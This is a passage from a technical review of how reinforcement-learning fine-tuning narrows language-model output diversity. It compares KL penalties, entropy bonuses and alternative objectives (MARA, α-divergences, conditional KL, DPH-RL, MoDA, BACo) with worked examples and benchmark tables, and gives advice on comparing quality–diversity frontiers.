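| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

With enough attempts, the base model solved more problems than the GRPO model, but not more than the model trained with differential smoothing. In this comparison, GRPO was slightly ahead of differential smoothing at 16, 64 and 128 attempts, although the paper describes differential smoothing's gain over GRPO as consistent at every number of attempts.

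### Instability and the choice of η

The error formula that Fu and colleagues derived implies that a small increase in η can take the optimal policy from almost always right to almost always wrong. Suppose wrong responses outnumber right ones by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which takes one extra nat of choice per token over 100 tokens. The optimal policy is then wrong 0.0015% of the time at η = 0.009, half the time at η = 0.01, and 99.99% of the time at η = 0.011. Longer responses lower the threshold η. A KL penalty raises it, because most wrong strings are nonsense that the reference almost never produces. Training runs without a KL penalty can still use an η above the threshold if they stop long before reaching the optimum, but the result depends on when they stop.

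A model can also increase its bonus by generating longer responses. If each token carries about one nat of entropy, 100 extra tokens at η = 0.01 add as much reward as a correct answer. The KL penalty barely discourages this when the extra text is what the reference model would have generated. A sudden rise in response length is therefore a useful warning sign, as is a rise in entropy without a rise in accuracy.

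Published experiments disagree about how carefully η needs tuning. Yu and colleagues found that performance was stable over a reasonable range of α/β and fell only when the ratio was so large that gradients vanished. The starting weights of the DPO-style loss suggest one cause of the vanishing gradients. Log-probabilities of sessions thousands of tokens long can differ by hundreds of nats, and multiplying these differences by a large η pushes many pairs into the flat part of the logistic function. In the mathematics experiments of Slocum and colleagues, raising α/β from 1.1 to 1.2 cut coverage on hard GSM8K problems from 58% to 43%, below ordinary DPO, but raised coverage on hard MATH problems from 29% to 32%. The same two models were tested on both benchmarks, so no single setting was best for both.

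The coefficient still needs tuning when the bonus is restricted to correct answers. Fu and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.00003 to 0.01 for effective entropy. Larger values kept entropy higher but could delay convergence, and the researchers settled on 0.0001. The bonus also depends on a reliable checker. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, the policy again earns the entropy bonus for them.

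A developer can also choose a target entropy instead of a value for η, much as the controller described earlier does for the KL. The comparison by Fu and colleagues includes AEPO, which adjusts training to hold entropy near a target. Its coverage was 70.7% for the smaller model and 78.1% for the larger one, about 1.2 points above the ordinary bonus for both, with similar accuracy. A target avoids the sudden jump in entropy that a slightly excessive η can cause, but it does not determine whether the entropy comes from different answers, different wordings or different mistakes.

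## Changing the objective when both controls fall short

An ideal learner can reach every point on the frontier for reward, sequence entropy and reverse KL by adjusting β and η, so no new objective can improve on that frontier. A new objective can still improve measures that the proof doesn't cover, such as entropy among correct answers or over meanings. It can also help a real training run that would otherwise end far from its optimum.

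Pan and colleagues propose quality-constrained entropy maximisation (QEMPO). Its optimal policy has the same form as the two-coefficient optimum derived earlier, which GX-Chen and colleagues also derive for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with an entropy bonus. Pan and colleagues claim that QEMPO's optimal policy has more entropy than RLHF's. It can have more entropy than RLHF without a bonus by accepting a different trade-off, but it cannot exceed the two-coefficient optimum.

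### Keeping the base model's proportions or equalising them

Suppose a developer wants a policy that is always correct. Let Z be the base model's accuracy on a prompt, and let p be the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities divided by Z. For any policy π that gives only correct answers:

KL(π || π0) = −log Z + KL(π || p)

The first term is the unavoidable price of never being wrong. The second is zero only if π equals p, so the always-correct policy closest to the base model keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. The one with the most entropy makes all correct answers equally likely. In the three-answer example, where the base model gives the correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the options are:

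| Policy | A | B | Entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the proportions | 0.778 | 0.222 | 0.530 | 0.105 |
| Raise them to the power 0.5 | 0.652 | 0.348 | 0.646 | 0.147 |
| Equalise | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.290 |

Equalising adds more KL when the proportions are very uneven. If one correct answer is 1,000 times as likely as the other, equalising them adds 2.8 nats. That increase may be worthwhile for story ideas, where a rare idea is as welcome as a common one. Equalising would be a mistake wherever the proportions themselves carry information, as in a simulated survey.

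### Equalising good answers through the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues equalise good answers by adjusting their rewards, a method they call mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer chooses a threshold τ, above which an answer counts as good, and the algorithm does the following for each batch:

1. It finds the sampled answers with a reward of at least τ and picks the one that is most probable under the reference. This answer, z, is the anchor.
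2. It replaces the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
3. It leaves all other rewards unchanged and trains with the usual KL penalty.

In the example with β = 0.1, A is the anchor and the reward for B rises from 1 to 1.125, which just cancels the KL penalty's bias toward A. The optimal policy therefore gives each answer probability 0.5. For a good answer, the adjusted reward and the KL penalty add up to a constant minus β log π(y), so MARA replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of the same strength, but only for good answers.

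An ordinary entropy bonus can also equalise A and B, but it equalises the wrong answers as well. Suppose the wrong answer's probability of 0.1 is spread over a million responses. With η = 0.1 and no KL penalty, the optimal policy is wrong 96% of the time. MARA with β = 0.1 keeps the reference's proportions among the wrong answers, and its optimal policy is wrong 0.0003% of the time. This is the extreme case of differential smoothing, with γₚ = β and γₙ = 0.

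MARA ignores reward differences above the threshold τ. In the earlier two-mode example, the common mode earns 0.75 and the rare one 1.0, and a KL penalty makes them equally likely only at β = 0.132. With τ = 0.7, MARA makes them equally likely at every β. At β = 0.01 it does this by lowering the rare mode's reward from 1.0 to 0.769, so the policy's average original reward is about 0.875 when it could be close to 1.

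GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the earlier task of outputting 1 or 2, where ordinary training almost always collapsed to one number. Many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often and were as accurate as the ordinary runs.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat prompts with a reward model, setting the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. The table shows results on NoveltyBench's curated prompts, with quality scored by a second reward model not used in training. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the others.

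| Model | Quality | N-gram diversity | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The gain in diversity is clearer for wording than for meaning. Embedding diversity was no higher than with RLOO and stayed below its value before training. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version has a convincing lead on that measure.

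This pattern fits the theory, because MARA equalises the probabilities of strings, not meanings. In the earlier example of three equally good meanings with 1, 40 and 2 wordings, MARA's optimal policy gives each of the 43 strings the same probability. The meaning with 40 wordings then gets 93% of the probability, and class entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.30, at a KL of 0.91. The simple task is the most favourable case because each of its two numbers has one wording.

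Experiments on drug discovery gave similar results. Adding MARA to a reinforcement learning method that generates molecules raised the number of unique high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. The count of structurally dissimilar molecules fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose from 35 to 36 on the second.

### Filtering the base model and choosing the divergence

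Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, keep the base model's proportions instead. Their target is p, the base model without its wrong answers. For right-or-wrong rewards, the optimal policy under a KL penalty approaches p as β approaches zero, so the target gives an ideal learner nothing new. The change is in how training measures the policy's distance from the target. They use the α-divergence:

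D_α(π, p) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

As α approaches 0, this becomes KL(p || π), which heavily penalises missing a correct answer. As α approaches 1, it becomes KL(π || p), which is infinite if the policy ever gives a wrong answer. Both measure distance from the target p, whereas the penalties in earlier sections measure distance from the reference.

Every value of α has the same minimum, π = p, but different values rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose p gives two correct answers equally often. An even policy gives each with probability 0.33 and is wrong 34% of the time. A lopsided policy gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 and is wrong 10% of the time.

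| α | Even policy | Lopsided policy | Closer to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.42 | 0.57 | even |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.58 | lopsided |
| 0.9 | 3.47 | 1.33 | lopsided |

A low α thus favours coverage, and a high α favours precision. In training, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy, checks them, and gives each the pseudo-reward (p/π)^(1−α) − 1, with a cap of 10 to limit noise. Computing p requires the base model's accuracy Z, which the algorithm estimates from four samples per problem. The pseudo-reward for a correct response depends on whether the policy gives it too rarely or too often:

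| α | Correct, half as likely as under p | Correct, twice as likely as under p | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +0.41 | −0.29 | −1 |
| 0.9 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −1 |
| 0.999 | +0.0007 | −0.0007 | −1 |

For α near 1, the pseudo-reward of a correct response is approximately −(1 − α) log(π/p), so the method works like a correctness reward with a KL penalty of strength 1 − α that applies only to correct answers. At α = 0.999 the penalty's strength is only 0.001, so the method is almost a plain correctness reward and does very little to restore an answer that is disappearing.

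Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7B model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. They used about 10,000 solvable problems and kept 200 for testing. In the table, coverage is the share of test problems with at least one valid proof in 256 attempts. Premise entropy measures the variety of lemmas the proofs use.

| Training | Accuracy, 1 attempt | Coverage, 256 attempts | Premise entropy |
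|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 2.69 |

Changing α traded accuracy against coverage, and GRPO with a KL penalty only partly matched this trade-off. The most useful setting may be α = 0.96, where the model was about as accurate as with unpenalised GRPO but solved ten more of the 200 problems. At the next setting, 0.97, it solved nine fewer than at 0.96, so differences of several problems may be noise. Coverage was highest at α = 0.25, but only three problems above GRPO with β = 0.1.

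A policy that always answers correctly, while keeping the base model's proportions among correct answers, has a KL from the base model of −log Z, where Z is the base model's probability of answering correctly. This is 0.6 nats on a problem that the base model solves 55% of the time and 4.6 nats on one that it solves 1% of the time. These figures apply only to that target policy, because the trained models were far from always correct. Without the cap on the pseudo-reward, training is unstable at α of about 0.5 or less. The evidence comes from only one model and one task.

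### Constraining only the correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty of 0.1 and α = 0.9 resist changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers about equally strongly. In the Lean experiment, however, α = 0.9 gave 6.3 points more accuracy and one point less coverage, probably because the ordinary penalty also discourages the shift from wrong answers to correct ones. The chain rule splits the ordinary KL into a part for this shift and a part for changes among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) penalises only the KL between the policy's and the reference's distributions among correct answers, which it calls the conditional KL. Raising accuracy from 1% to 100% without changing the proportions among correct answers adds 4.6 nats of ordinary KL but no conditional KL.

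The penalty is easy to estimate. For each correct sample, the algorithm computes log(π/π_ref) and subtracts the average log ratio of all correct samples for that prompt. It then subtracts β times the difference from the sample's reward. Suppose three correct samples have log ratios of 2, 1 and 0. Their rewards change by −β, 0 and +β, so the reward falls for the answer whose probability has grown most relative to π_ref and rises for the one whose probability has grown least. If all three had a log ratio of 2, their rewards would not change.

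For an ideal learner, the optimum is the filtered target p at every β above zero, because the policy can become fully accurate without incurring any penalty. The optimum under an ordinary KL penalty is already very close to p when β is 0.05 or below. The practical advantage is that a developer can raise β to protect variety without directly limiting accuracy.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO for up to 20 passes through the data. A conditional KL penalty of strength 1 preserved the entropy among correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty of strength 0.3, and gave higher accuracy throughout. Models trained without a penalty did better on problems similar to the training set, but their coverage collapsed on the much harder Apex competition problems. The conditional penalty did better than an ordinary penalty of similar strength on both sets of problems.

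Total entropy is a poor measure of lost variety. In these runs, wrong answers usually had several times as much entropy as correct ones, so total entropy fell as accuracy rose, even where the correct answers remained varied.

With this penalty, however, nothing limits how far the wrong answers drift from the reference. The penalty also needs at least two correct samples. With eight samples per prompt, its expected strength is proportional to 7/8 when all are correct but only 1/8 when two are, so it protects variety least on hard problems. To equalise the probabilities of correct answers instead, a developer could replace log(π/π_ref) with log π in the same calculation.

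### Rehearsing what the model already knows

A single β applies to every prompt, whether or not the model has mastered it. DPH-RL, the method Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Choice of Divergence*, samples eight answers to each training prompt from the starting model and separates the prompts it nearly always solves from the rest. The model then trains on the harder prompts using the reward with no divergence penalty, and on the mastered prompts using only a penalty for moving away from stored correct answers.

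With forward KL, the penalty amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers. On mastered prompts, the optimum is again the filtered target p. On the others, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal. DPH-RL therefore protects variety more on some prompts than on others, which a shared β cannot do, but it does not directly protect variety on the unmastered prompts, where the model still has the most to learn.

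The method can also use the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the policy and the reference from their midpoint. Unlike forward KL, it never exceeds log 2. It also does less to restore an answer as the policy's probability of giving that answer approaches zero. By the published formula, once the policy gives a stored answer 1% as often as the starting model did, the JS loss raises that answer's log-probability only about 2% as strongly as forward KL does.

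Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for Bird, a benchmark of questions about databases. They also tested it on Spider, another database benchmark, and on six sets of mathematics problems it had not trained on. The first column for each database benchmark gives accuracy with greedy decoding, and the mathematics column averages coverage over 8 to 64 attempts. All numbers are percentages.

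| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, greedy | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |
| DPH-RL, JS on all prompts | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 | not reported |

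DPH-RL preserved mathematical skill almost completely, though training included no mathematics. On the database tasks, coverage at 16 attempts still fell below the starting model's. The only exception was the version that applied both losses to every prompt, which exceeded the starting model's coverage on Bird but had lower greedy accuracy than GRPO. Protecting only the 692 of 8,958 prompts that the model solved in all eight attempts was enough to reach 61.4% greedy accuracy and 73.5% coverage on Bird.

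Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the JS version raised its average coverage on mathematics from 65.4% to 70.7%, while GRPO raised it to 67.7%. Llama's average fell from 55.1% to 54.2% with the JS version and to 51.8% with GRPO.

Li and colleagues conclude that reverse KL is a primary cause of the collapse, but their comparison changes the data as well as the divergence. DPH-RL rehearses stored correct answers, while an ordinary reverse KL penalty acts on the policy's fresh samples, right or wrong. They also tried α-divergences between reverse and forward KL. The version closest to reverse KL still averaged 57.9% on mathematics, compared with 48.5% for the ordinary reverse KL penalty. If that version used the same stored answers as the rest of DPH-RL, rehearsal probably matters more than the choice of divergence.

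### Rewarding different meanings directly

All of these methods still treat two wordings of the same idea as different answers. A reward for differences in meaning avoids this. The objective could add a bonus whenever two samples for the same prompt belong to different classes of meaning. This happens with probability 1 − Σ P(c)², which depends only on the class probabilities P(c). In the example with 43 strings, a large bonus therefore brings the model close to the policy with equal class probabilities, which no choice of β and η can produce.

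A diversity bonus has to depend on quality too, or it will reward irrelevant text. DARLING, a reinforcement learning method from 2025, multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. A response that scores zero for quality gets no reward however unusual it is, but a mediocre response can compensate by being different. A response that scores 0.5 for quality and 0.8 for diversity gets the same reward as one that scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for diversity.

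*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a threshold instead. Its method, MoDA, also gives the model a way to coordinate its answers. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, under instructions that run from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no meaning at first, but the reward encourages each role to specialise.

The quality threshold for each prompt comes from the scores of five answers by the original model. It equals the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the highest score and the average. If the five scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the fraction is one half, the threshold is 2. A response above the threshold earns a diversity reward of (1 − s)/2, where s is its cosine similarity to the nearest of the other five responses. Every response also receives a separate quality reward, and penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and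 revealing the role number.

Scoring each response by its distance to the nearest other response prevents one outlier from raising the diversity reward of a repetitive group. If six responses express only two ideas, with three responses for each, every response has a near-duplicate and receives almost no diversity reward, even though the average distance between responses would still be high.

With Qwen3-8B as the starting model, MoDA raised average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 10.3 points. Its embedding diversity was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO, which applies DPO to pairs chosen for both quality and diversity. The higher embedding diversity is partly expected because MoDA's training rewards a similar measure. In a simpler test, the models were asked for a shade of blue 100 times, and MoDA gave 40 different shades while the original model gave 18. Isolating the effect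 of training requires giving the original model the same role numbers, because varying the prompt can itself vary the answers.

Unlike a penalty or bonus, choosing a role number at random before each answer produces a mixture of policies, which a network may be unable to represent with a single prompt. The earlier example of three network policies showed that such a mixture can dominate a policy that β and η never select. The mixture is also closer to the reference than its parts are on average. If the reference behaves the same for every role number, the mixture's KL equals the average KL of the roles minus the mutual information between role and response. With six roles whose responses never overlap, the mixture's KL is lower than the average by log 6, or 1.8 nats.

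Users can leave out the role number when they want one standard answer. This does not restore the original model, because all roles share the same weights. Higher benchmark scores show that the model retained its capabilities, but not that its KL divergence from the original model is small.

### Is the target or the route to blame?

These methods rest on different explanations of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target distribution. They argue that, with typical settings, the best possible policy under the objective is already narrow, so even perfect training would produce a narrow policy. Kruszewski and colleagues place the cause "not in the target distribution itself, but in the divergence used to approximate it". They argue that minimising the reverse KL to a good target leads a limited network to concentrate on part of that target.

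Part of the disagreement is about what counts as diverse. If the base model gives one correct proof 10,000 times as often as another, the filtered target keeps that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues would call that target collapsed, while Kruszewski and colleagues would say it preserves all of the base model's diversity.

With graded rewards and a β of 0.001, the optimal policy gives almost all its probability to the highest-scoring response, so a different training method with the same target would not help. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target cannot explain a loss of coverage relative to the base model, because the filtered target solves every problem that the base model ever solves. Yet GRPO's coverage in Lean fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. Those runs used β = 0, which made every always-correct policy equally good under the objective, so the training process determined which one they moved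 towards.

Huang and colleagues offer a third explanation, accumulated sampling noise, much like the drift in the planning study. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers equally often, and a noisy update changes one probability to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal chance. The expected probability is still 0.5, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving every sample the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn. Entropy fell over time, even when the reward was −1 and each update made the sampled responses less likely. In reinforcement learning, methods that made updates less noisy also reduced the loss of entropy.

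The existing experiments do not distinguish between the three accounts. MARA's success shows that training with a reverse KL penalty can produce a varied policy when the target is even. But ordinary training on the same task lost an answer that its target would have kept. An even target may keep the probabilities of both answers further from zero, so noise is less likely to eliminate either. In the Lean experiment, the runs with a low α kept more variety but also gained less accuracy, so some of them may have kept it because training changed them less.

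Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually during training. If the final model covers more than a model trained at the high α throughout, the path of training matters. If it covers no more, the network's limits probably determine the result. This test distinguishes between two versions of their account, but it does not vary the target.

A better test would use a task with two correct answers that the reference gives in a ratio of 9 to 1. Researchers would train towards two targets, one with the 9 to 1 ratio and one with equal proportions, and would minimise the forward KL to each target in some runs and the reverse KL in others. They would compare runs at equal accuracy and repeat them with larger batches. The accounts predict different results:

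| Main cause | Changing the target | Changing the divergence | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | final ratio follows the target | little effect | little effect |
| Divergence | reverse KL still loses variety | forward KL stays closer to both targets | little effect |
| Sampling noise | even target loses an answer less often | helps if it corrects errors more strongly | less loss of variety |

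A network can easily represent both targets in this task, so any difference between the results of forward and reverse KL would have to come from training, not from the network's limits. Repeating the comparison on Lean proofs, with checkpoints matched for accuracy, would show whether those limits matter for long responses.

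## Comparing frontiers and finding the cause of a gap

A run can fall short of the frontier because of its objective, its training or its network, and each cause needs a different fix. It can also look worse than it is because the measurements are noisy or the comparison is unfair, so the developer has to establish that a gap exists before trying to explain it.

### Designing the sweep

A grid over β and η is awkward because raising η at a fixed β both flattens the policy and weakens the reward's influence. It is easier to vary the total β+η, which sets how much the reward counts, and the flattening exponent s = β/(β+η). For example, a total of 0.1 with s = 0.9 means β = 0.09 and η = 0.01.

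The total should change by a constant factor between settings, as in a sweep of β alone. With long responses, most useful values of s are close to 1, because even s = 0.99 can add several nats of sequence entropy. For rewards of 0 and 1, a reasonable first grid combines totals of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 with s values of 1, 0.99, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.7. With three seeds per setting, these 20 settings require 60 runs. Running every setting once and then adding seeds near the frontier takes fewer runs, but it may miss a good setting whose only run went badly.

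The developer should save checkpoints throughout each run and plot them as extra points. A checkpoint may be far from the optimum for its coefficients, but it is still a usable policy and may dominate the final one.

With so many points, some will look good by luck. If 60 equally good policies are each measured with a standard error of 1 nat, the best-looking one will appear, on average, about 2.3 nats better than it is. One set of held-out prompts should therefore be used to choose the frontier points, and a second set to report their results.

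Every policy should answer the same prompts, so that differences between prompts cancel. Suppose entropy has a standard deviation of 20 nats across prompts, but the difference in entropy between two policies on the same prompt has a standard deviation of only 5 nats. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 1 nat for each policy's mean and 0.25 nats for the mean difference. To check how much the frontier depends on the sample of prompts, the developer can resample the prompts with replacement 1,000 times, mark the dominated points each time, and report how often each point is undominated.

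Resampling prompts does not capture the variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires training with more seeds. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side with three seeds, and about 1.2 with five.

### Comparing at matched quality or KL

Two methods often produce points that don't dominate each other. The developer then has to compare them at the same value of one measure, as Pynadath and colleagues recommend. For example, if two models have the same cross-entropy to a reference, the one with higher entropy has the lower KL.

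If one model has both lower cross-entropy and lower entropy, which model has the lower KL depends on the exact values. Suppose model A has a cross-entropy of 3.0 nats per token and an entropy of 2.7, while model B has 2.8 and 2.4. B has the better generative perplexity (16.4 compared with 20.1) but the higher KL (0.4 nats per token compared with 0.3).

Pynadath and colleagues can't make this subtraction, because their word-frequency entropy can at best rank models. They defend the ranking on the grounds that word-frequency entropy is an approximate upper limit on entropy per token, but a model with a higher limit can still have less entropy. For a policy that generates one token at a time, the developer can calculate the KL directly from log-probabilities.

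Even an exact KL describes a model at only one setting, so Pynadath and colleagues vary the temperature and compare whole curves of perplexity against entropy. Of the three models they tested, a diffusion model called Duo had the best perplexity when word-frequency entropy matched that of real web text (about 5.4 nats). Another diffusion model, CANDI, had the highest entropy when perplexity matched that of real text (about 17.5). The curves cross, so neither model is better everywhere.

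Aligned policies must also be compared at equal reward. Two policies rarely have the same reward, but the mixing argument from the derivation allows interpolation. If one policy is 90% accurate and another is 98% accurate, sending a random quarter of requests to the first and the rest to the second gives 96% accuracy, with entropy and KL no worse than the weighted averages. Linear interpolation between two measured points therefore gives a safe estimate of what is attainable, but extrapolation beyond them does not.

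### Hypervolume

Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number. With two measures, it is the area that the frontier's points dominate, bounded by a reference point that represents the worst acceptable result. With three, it is a volume.

Suppose method X produces two policies, one with a KL of 2 and an entropy of 10, and the other with a KL of 4 and an entropy of 14. Method Y produces one policy, with a KL of 8 and an entropy of 17. If the reference point is at a KL of 10 and an entropy of 8, X's first policy contributes a strip 2 wide and 2 high, and its second adds one 6 wide and 6 high, for a total area of 40.

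| Method | Reference at KL 10, entropy 8 | Reference at KL 20, entropy 8 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 100 |
| Y | 18 | 108 |

Moving the reference point from a KL of 10 to a KL of 20 reverses the ranking, even though the policies are the same. A distant reference point favours the method with the highest entropy, because the comparison counts its lead in entropy over a wider range of KL values. The developer should choose the reference point before seeing the results, based on what would make a policy unusable, and check whether a different choice changes the ranking.

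Changing the units of an axis multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change, but switching to a logarithmic axis can change it. Adding a measured point never lowers a method's hypervolume, so a method with 50 checkpoints has an advantage over one with five, partly because it has more chances of a lucky measurement.

### Cheap methods that training should beat

Several methods produce a range of policies from existing models. If one of these policies clearly dominates a trained policy, the trained policy is not on the attainable frontier.

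The cheapest to use is weight interpolation, which averages the parameters of the models before and after alignment:

θ = (1 − λ) θ_ref + λ θ_aligned

The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original, and the developer can vary λ without training. But averaging parameters does not average the distributions, so no formula predicts where the result will lie.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, combine the outputs of the two models instead. Their method rests on the fact that, for the optimal policy π_β at a given KL coefficient, the log ratio of π_β to π_ref equals r/β minus a constant. Multiplying that log ratio by λ therefore has the same effect as dividing β by λ:

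π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_β(y) / π_ref(y)]^λ

Setting λ = 0.5 for a model trained at β = 0.1 gives the optimum for β = 0.2, and setting λ = 2 gives the optimum for β = 0.05. Applying the formula exactly would require normalising over all possible responses, so Liu and colleagues apply it to each next token. They multiply the aligned model's logits (the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities) by λ and the reference model's by 1 − λ, then add the results. This token-by-token version has the same weakness as temperature scaling.

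They tested the approximation on a model that summarises Reddit posts. They trained it at β = 0.1, realigned it to values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained it from scratch at those values. Another language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and in both cases a β below 0.1 would have been better. In an example with a 7B chat model, λ = 10 made the text partly incoherent. These tests measured quality, not variety, so they don't establish that realignment also reproduces a retrained model's entropy.

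Realignment doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues found that interpolating the weights instead avoids this cost but performs worse.

The same algebra extends to an entropy bonus, although Liu and colleagues don't use it that way. To imitate coefficients β′ and η′ with a model trained at β alone, the logits need these weights:

- aligned model: β/(β′+η′)
- reference model: (β′−β)/(β′+η′)

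The weights add up to the new flattening exponent. With β = 0.1 and a target of β′ = η′ = 0.05, they are 1 and −0.5. In the earlier three-answer example, applying these weights to whole responses gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.652 and 0.348, which is the optimum derived there. With real text, the result is only a rough preview of the grid, because it relies on the token-by-token approximation and assumes that the aligned model reached its own optimum.

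### Switching between models word by word

BACo, a method by Wang and colleagues, combines a base model with its aligned version by choosing one of them to write each word. The aligned model always writes the first token, and a response can end only when the aligned model's most likely next token is the end marker. In BACo's best version, the aligned model also writes punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the base model writes the next word if the probability of its most likely token is below a threshold, which usually means that many continuations are plausible. Varying the threshold traces a curve between quality and diversity.

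Wang and colleagues score these curves with Coverage, a simplified hypervolume. They rescale quality so that the base model scores 0 and the aligned model scores 1, both at a temperature of 1. They rescale diversity so that the aligned model scores 0 and the theoretical maximum is 1. Coverage is the area under a method's curve within this square, averaged over 22 pairs of measures. The published definition discards points outside the square, so a policy of higher quality than the aligned model adds nothing to Coverage, even if its outputs are diverse.

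The table shows Coverage for Llama-3-8B on three sets of prompts. Nudging is an earlier method in which a base model writes and an aligned model inserts some of the tokens.

| Method | NoveltyBench | WildChat | Story continuations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, varying temperature | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.194 | 0.186 |
| Nudging | 0.176 | 0.408 | 0.199 | 0.261 |
| BACo | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.403 |

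The paper's headline result is a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality. This appears to be BACo's Coverage on NoveltyBench alone, 0.474, minus Nudging's average over all three datasets, 0.261. Subtracting the same average from 0.451, the NoveltyBench Coverage of a version that chooses between the models at random, gives the 19.0% that the paper reports for that version. If this is how the figure was calculated, the 21.3% is a difference in area rather than a relative gain, and it compares results from different sets of prompts. Comparing averages over the same three datasets gives BACo a lead of 0.142. Its lead over the best baseline ranges from 0.274 on NoveltyBench to 0.055 on WildChat.

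The random version's score suggests that much of the gain comes from mixing the two models, regardless of how they are mixed. Its lead is smaller on measures of meaning, where it scored 0.409 and the best version scored 0.452. With a second pair of models, from the Olmo 2 family, Nudging had higher Coverage than BACo (0.281 compared with 0.236), though BACo supplied far more of the combined frontier.

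Four annotators compared sets of answers from BACo and the aligned model at nearly equal reward scores. They preferred BACo's sets for overall diversity 79% of the time on NoveltyBench and 64% on WildChat, but the test used only 20 prompts from each dataset, and agreement between annotators was low. On the test hardware, BACo took 22.9 seconds per response, compared with 9.8 for the aligned model, and used nearly twice as much memory.

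These curves relate diversity to quality, so a developer who cares about fidelity also has to measure the KL from the base model. The next-token KL is essentially zero wherever the base model generates the next token, so almost all of BACo's KL comes from the tokens that the aligned model generates.

### Ruling out noise

Five causes can produce a measured gap. Noise in the estimates is the easiest to test. The developer measures the same checkpoint twice, with fresh samples each time, and compares the difference with the gap. The spread between training runs with different seeds gives a similar check for training noise. A gap no larger than these differences doesn't need another explanation.

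An estimate can also be steady but biased. Measuring again with ten times as many samples reveals much of this bias, because bias due to sample size shrinks while a real gap remains. The exception is a gap measured against the estimated ideal frontier, because that gap usually widens with more samples.

### Checking the diversity measure

Training may have optimised a different kind of diversity from the one the developer wants. To test this, the developer can plot the same checkpoints twice, first with sequence entropy, which β and η control, and then with the measure that matters to users, such as distinct answers or class entropy. If the policies lie near the frontier on the first plot but well inside it on the second, the mismatch between the two measures explains the gap. The three-class example has this mismatch, since flattening raises sequence entropy but lowers class entropy. More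 training at the same coefficients won't close the gap, but an objective that rewards differences in meaning might.

### Locating the objective's optimum

Even with the right measure of diversity, the best policy under the objective may not be on the desired frontier. For prompts with a short list of possible answers, the developer can compute this policy from the formula and add it to the plot. For longer responses, the developer can estimate it by reweighting samples if s is close to 1.

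When the optimum is in the wrong place, a common reason is that the reference policy differs from the base model. In the earlier example, the base model gives two answers equally often and the reference gives them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If both answers are equally good and only a KL penalty is used, the optimum is the reference itself, which the base model dominates. If the computed optimum is poor, the developer has to change the reference, the reward or the coefficients.

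### Training that stops short or runs too long

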